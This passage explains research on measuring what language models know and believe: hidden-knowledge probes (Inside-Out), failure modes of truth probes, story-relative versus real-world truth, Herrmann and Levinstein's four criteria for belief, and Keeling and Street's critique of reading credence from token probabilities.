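Facts that a model learned in training can also be missing from its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how many, with a definition of knowledge that applies equally to probabilities and hidden states. A model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores correct answers above incorrect ones:

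K = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / number of pairs

Each pair joins a correct answer with a plausible incorrect one. K is 1 if every correct answer beats every incorrect one.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, on who someone married, who made a product, which label released a recording and who wrote a book. They collected 1,000 answers per question from each of three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored every answer in four ways. Three used only output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The fourth used a linear probe on the hidden states after the question and the answer.

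One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
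| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative lead over the best other method averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts.

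A low probability for "Volvo Buses" partly reflects its wording, since most people would just write "Volvo". The researchers did not try the correction for rare wordings that Holtzman and colleagues proposed. The probability of the answer measures recall, whereas the probe tests recognition because the answer is already in the context. The probability of "True" is the fairer comparison because it also tests recognition, and the probe outperformed that too.

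The probe had an advantage over the three probability scores because it was trained on questions with labelled answers and they were not. A better way of using the output probabilities might therefore close some of the gap. But the probe could not have succeeded just by favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability, because it picked out answers that the model never wrote.

The practical gain was small. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32%.

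### Probes that respond to the wrong thing

Probes can also make errors that are easy to mistake for discoveries about the model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of *truth probe*, which should separate true statements from false ones, by putting a premise before each statement. For example, a good probe should rate "The children are wet" as more likely to be true after a premise saying that a picture shows four children playing in water. An unrelated premise should make no difference.

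On school science questions, relevant premises moved the scores from a probe of Llama 2 7B in the expected direction. Statements scored 0.50 on average without a premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. The researchers had built this probe from statements without premises, so it had not simply learned to match statements to premises.

But irrelevant premises also shifted the probe's scores. On average, an unrelated premise had about 90% as much effect as the real one, and a string of random characters had slightly more effect than the real one. Training the probe on statements with premises cut both figures to between 50% and 60%. The model's output probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" had the same weakness, with shifts of 90% and 96%, so they are no more reliable here than the probe.

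A truth probe's reading may therefore change when nothing relevant has changed. It can even reverse, as it did along the "factuality" direction that Lampinen and colleagues tracked through a conversation.

Probes can also miss information that the model has. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects are moved into and out of boxes. Probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's hidden state at the last token. The model may never assemble a full list of contents, since it can look back to the relevant box when asked about it, much as in the lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found. The paper also warns that its probe scores could be too high, because most objects are absent from any given box and a probe that always answers "not present" will often be right.

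The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* looked for a developing opinion about the answer while Gemma 3 27B reasoned in writing about 500 two-choice questions. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. Linear probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The post concludes that the model mostly works out its answer at the end, by rereading what it has written. But with only 500 questions and about 5,000 dimensions, the probes may have been too weak to detect an earlier opinion.

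A reply under the post reports a case in which the output probabilities revealed more than the probe. At the last token, where the smaller Gemma 2 9B is about to end its turn, the probe's accuracy dropped, but the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B" still identified the answer, although neither letter was likely to come next.

### From presence to use

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) noted an earlier mismatch between probes and predictions. Probes had recovered the changing state of the world from models that read simple instructions, but similar models did badly when their predictions had to reflect that state. Either the models did not capture the state, or they captured it but did not use it.

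Interventions can separate these possibilities, and for grammar the expected result is clear. A model that has just read "People" should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If researchers change the representation from plural to singular, the probability of "is" should rise.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true. Shifting the hidden states from the "true" side of a direction to the "false" side should lower the probability of "True". Herrmann and Levinstein count a systematic change like this as evidence that the model uses the direction, but they note that belief is harder to test than grammar. An honest speaker and a liar both rely on what they believe but say opposite things, so researchers can't tell which change in the output to expect unless they know what the model is trying to do.

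In a different test on Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a premise towards "false". The probe's rating of the statement that followed from the premise fell, as it should, but by ten percentage points at most, and its ratings of statements that the premise contradicted rose. The direction therefore plays a part in how the model combines premises with conclusions, but other things evidently matter too. Because the researchers measured the result along the same direction, the test shows that one internal state affects another, but not how much the model's answers would change.

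Even a large effect on the output wouldn't establish what a truth direction represents, just as it wouldn't for the directions for user traits. Researchers build truth probes from well-settled facts because they need to know the right answers, and most such facts are also widely believed. A direction for "widely believed" would therefore pass the same tests, and pushing a model along it would probably also make "True" more likely. Testing on statements that are true but widely disbelieved would distinguish the two, but those are also the statements on which it is least clear what the model ought to believe.

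### True in the story

If researchers solved these problems and could measure any probability without distortion, could they use those probabilities to determine how confident the model is in a claim?

Imagine a fantasy story in which the moon is made of glass. Ilse, who has never left her village, is convinced that it is ice. A good model should make these predictions:

| Text so far | Likely next word | What the prediction depends on |
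|---|---|---|
| Ilse thinks the moon is made of | ice | what Ilse believes |
| Ilse was wrong. The moon was made of | glass | what is true in the story |
| The author looked up from her desk at the real moon, which is made of | rock | what is true in the world |

Even a model that was certain the real moon is rock should make all three predictions. Its high probability for "glass" is a correct prediction about a story and doesn't imply any belief about the real moon.

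The same point holds when the source of the text is uncertain. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over the possible sources, as with the two biased coins. Suppose the context makes it 95% likely that the text is a fantasy and 5% likely that it is an astronomy article. If the fantasy would continue with "glass" 90% of the time and the article almost never would, the probability of "glass" is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This calculation doesn't use the model's own confidence that the moon is made of glass.

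A model's uncertainty about a fact can indirectly affect its next-token probabilities. Encyclopedia articles are usually accurate, so a model that is unsure of a fact should spread its probability over several answers when predicting the text of one. The probability it gives each answer is then close to its credence that the answer is true. But the model is still predicting what the author wrote, including any mistakes.

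Truth and probability can also diverge in ordinary factual sentences. A comment on the forum post *how well do truth probes generalise* reports the correlation between truth and the log probability Llama 2 70B assigned to negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." The correlation was −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for statements about Spanish translations. The false statements tended to be more probable, presumably because words like "Beijing" and "China" often occur together. Truth probes often still worked on these statements, so they were not just measuring how likely the text was.

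The hidden states may represent some of these viewpoints separately. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, whose linear probes could recover both what a story's main character would believe and what an all-knowing reader would believe. That helps to separate what Ilse believes (ice) from what is true in the story (glass), but it does not isolate what the model represents as true outside the story.

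### Four standards for a belief

Economists can measure how confident people are by offering them bets, or by paying them according to the Brier score of their forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't spend money and may not be motivated by it. They suggest looking inside the model for a representation that functions as a belief, and they propose four standards for recognising one. Each standard can be met to some degree. They meant the standards for internal representations, but next-token probabilities can be judged by them too.

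*Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right about things the model should have learned. It matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. The probability that a text contains a claim does badly on this criterion, as the negated sentences show. The probability of a "yes" to a direct question does better. In Schouten and colleagues' science questions, the output probabilities of Llama 2 7B favoured the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the probe built without premises.

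*Coherence* means that confidence in related claims is consistent. Confidence in a claim and in its negation should add up to one, and rewording a claim should not change confidence in it. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement, so a believer should be equally sure of both. The next-token probabilities after a single prompt always add up to one, but this constrains only the tokens that could follow that prompt. The probability of "yes" can still differ between two wordings of a question, and in practice it often does.

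A probe can also be coherent without tracking what is actually true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "true at world w", where w is an imagined world, obeys all the same rules as actual truth. In Ilse's world, the moon is glass, it is not ice, and it is either glass or ice. A probe that tracked what is true in the story could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about the real moon every time.

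*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects, so that researchers can use it where they don't already know the answers. Researchers can ask a model "true or false?" about any topic, but the biases in its output probabilities change with the subject and the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for wording, for example, raised accuracy on one set of science questions and lowered it on another. Internal representations do not clearly meet this standard either. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences.

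*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output. The next-token distribution does not meet this condition because it is the output. The model calculates it last, so nothing in the same pass can depend on it. The software then picks a token and adds only that token to the text, so a word chosen with a probability of 0.51 looks the same in the context as one chosen with 0.99. Later positions can access earlier hidden states through attention, but not the distributions calculated from them.

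By these standards, therefore, a next-token probability cannot be a belief. At most it could be a sign of one, just as a person's bet is a sign of what they believe.

### From "Yes" to a degree of confidence

Keeling and Street question whether a token's probability is a reliable symptom of a model's confidence. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, since many want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. If so, some rule must connect the probability of a token to confidence in a claim. They consider three candidate rules and reject them all.

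Suppose that someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, and the first token of its reply has these invented probabilities:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure, Absolutely and other ways of agreeing | 0.10 |
| No and other ways of disagreeing | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.13 |

The simplest rule is to treat the probability of "Yes", 0.50, as the model's credence, but this ignores the other ways of agreeing. Adding their probabilities gives 0.60. However, any probability assigned to unrelated tokens still lowers the model's apparent confidence, and the model's credences in the claim and its negation won't add up to one. Dividing by the total probability of agreement and disagreement fixes both problems and gives 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80.

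Keeling and Street object that this last rule throws away "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. It is hard to see how to include it, because the confidence the word expresses is different from the probability the model gives the word. A 12% chance of "Probably" doesn't mean that the model is 12% confident in the claim or that it has definitely answered "probably". Whatever the rule, rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may also give a different number.

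They are somewhat more open to asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, if researchers use a temperature of 1 and keep unlikely tokens. But they see no established reason why a model's credence should be reflected in how its answers vary. They also do not accept the success of truth probes as proof that models have credences, because the probes would work just as well if the model had *desires* that happened to line up with the truth.

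Some sceptics say that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text could likewise reward it for tracking what is true. This argument leaves open that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any of the rules for measuring them work.

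The best reply to Keeling and Street is that a measurement doesn't need an exact rule. People's stated confidence also varies with the wording and the day, and Keeling and Street accept that a human credence only disposes someone to report a figure in the right range. Researchers could ask about a claim in many wordings and check whether the answers rise and fall together as the evidence changes. If they did, a single underlying degree of confidence would be a natural explanation. Keeling and Street mention averaging over wordings in a footnote, but again ask why it should work.

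Nakkiran and colleagues' later account of calibration gives part of an answer. It implies that pre-training rewards a base model for giving each answer about as often as it is right, however the answer is worded. That would connect the spread of a model's answers to its information about the world. It doesn't settle the question, because a model could get the same result by imitating well-calibrated writers, a possibility Keeling and Street also raise.

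Intervening on a model's internal states could test the reply more directly. If changing one state shifted the model's answers to every wording of a question, and also shifted decisions that depend on the claim, that state would function much like a credence. The behavioural evidence so far is discouraging. Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between models' judgements of sentences and the probabilities the models assigned to them. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated opinions and their actions changed at different rates during debates. Both results could come from poor measurements of a single underlying confidence, or from models that have no such confidence.
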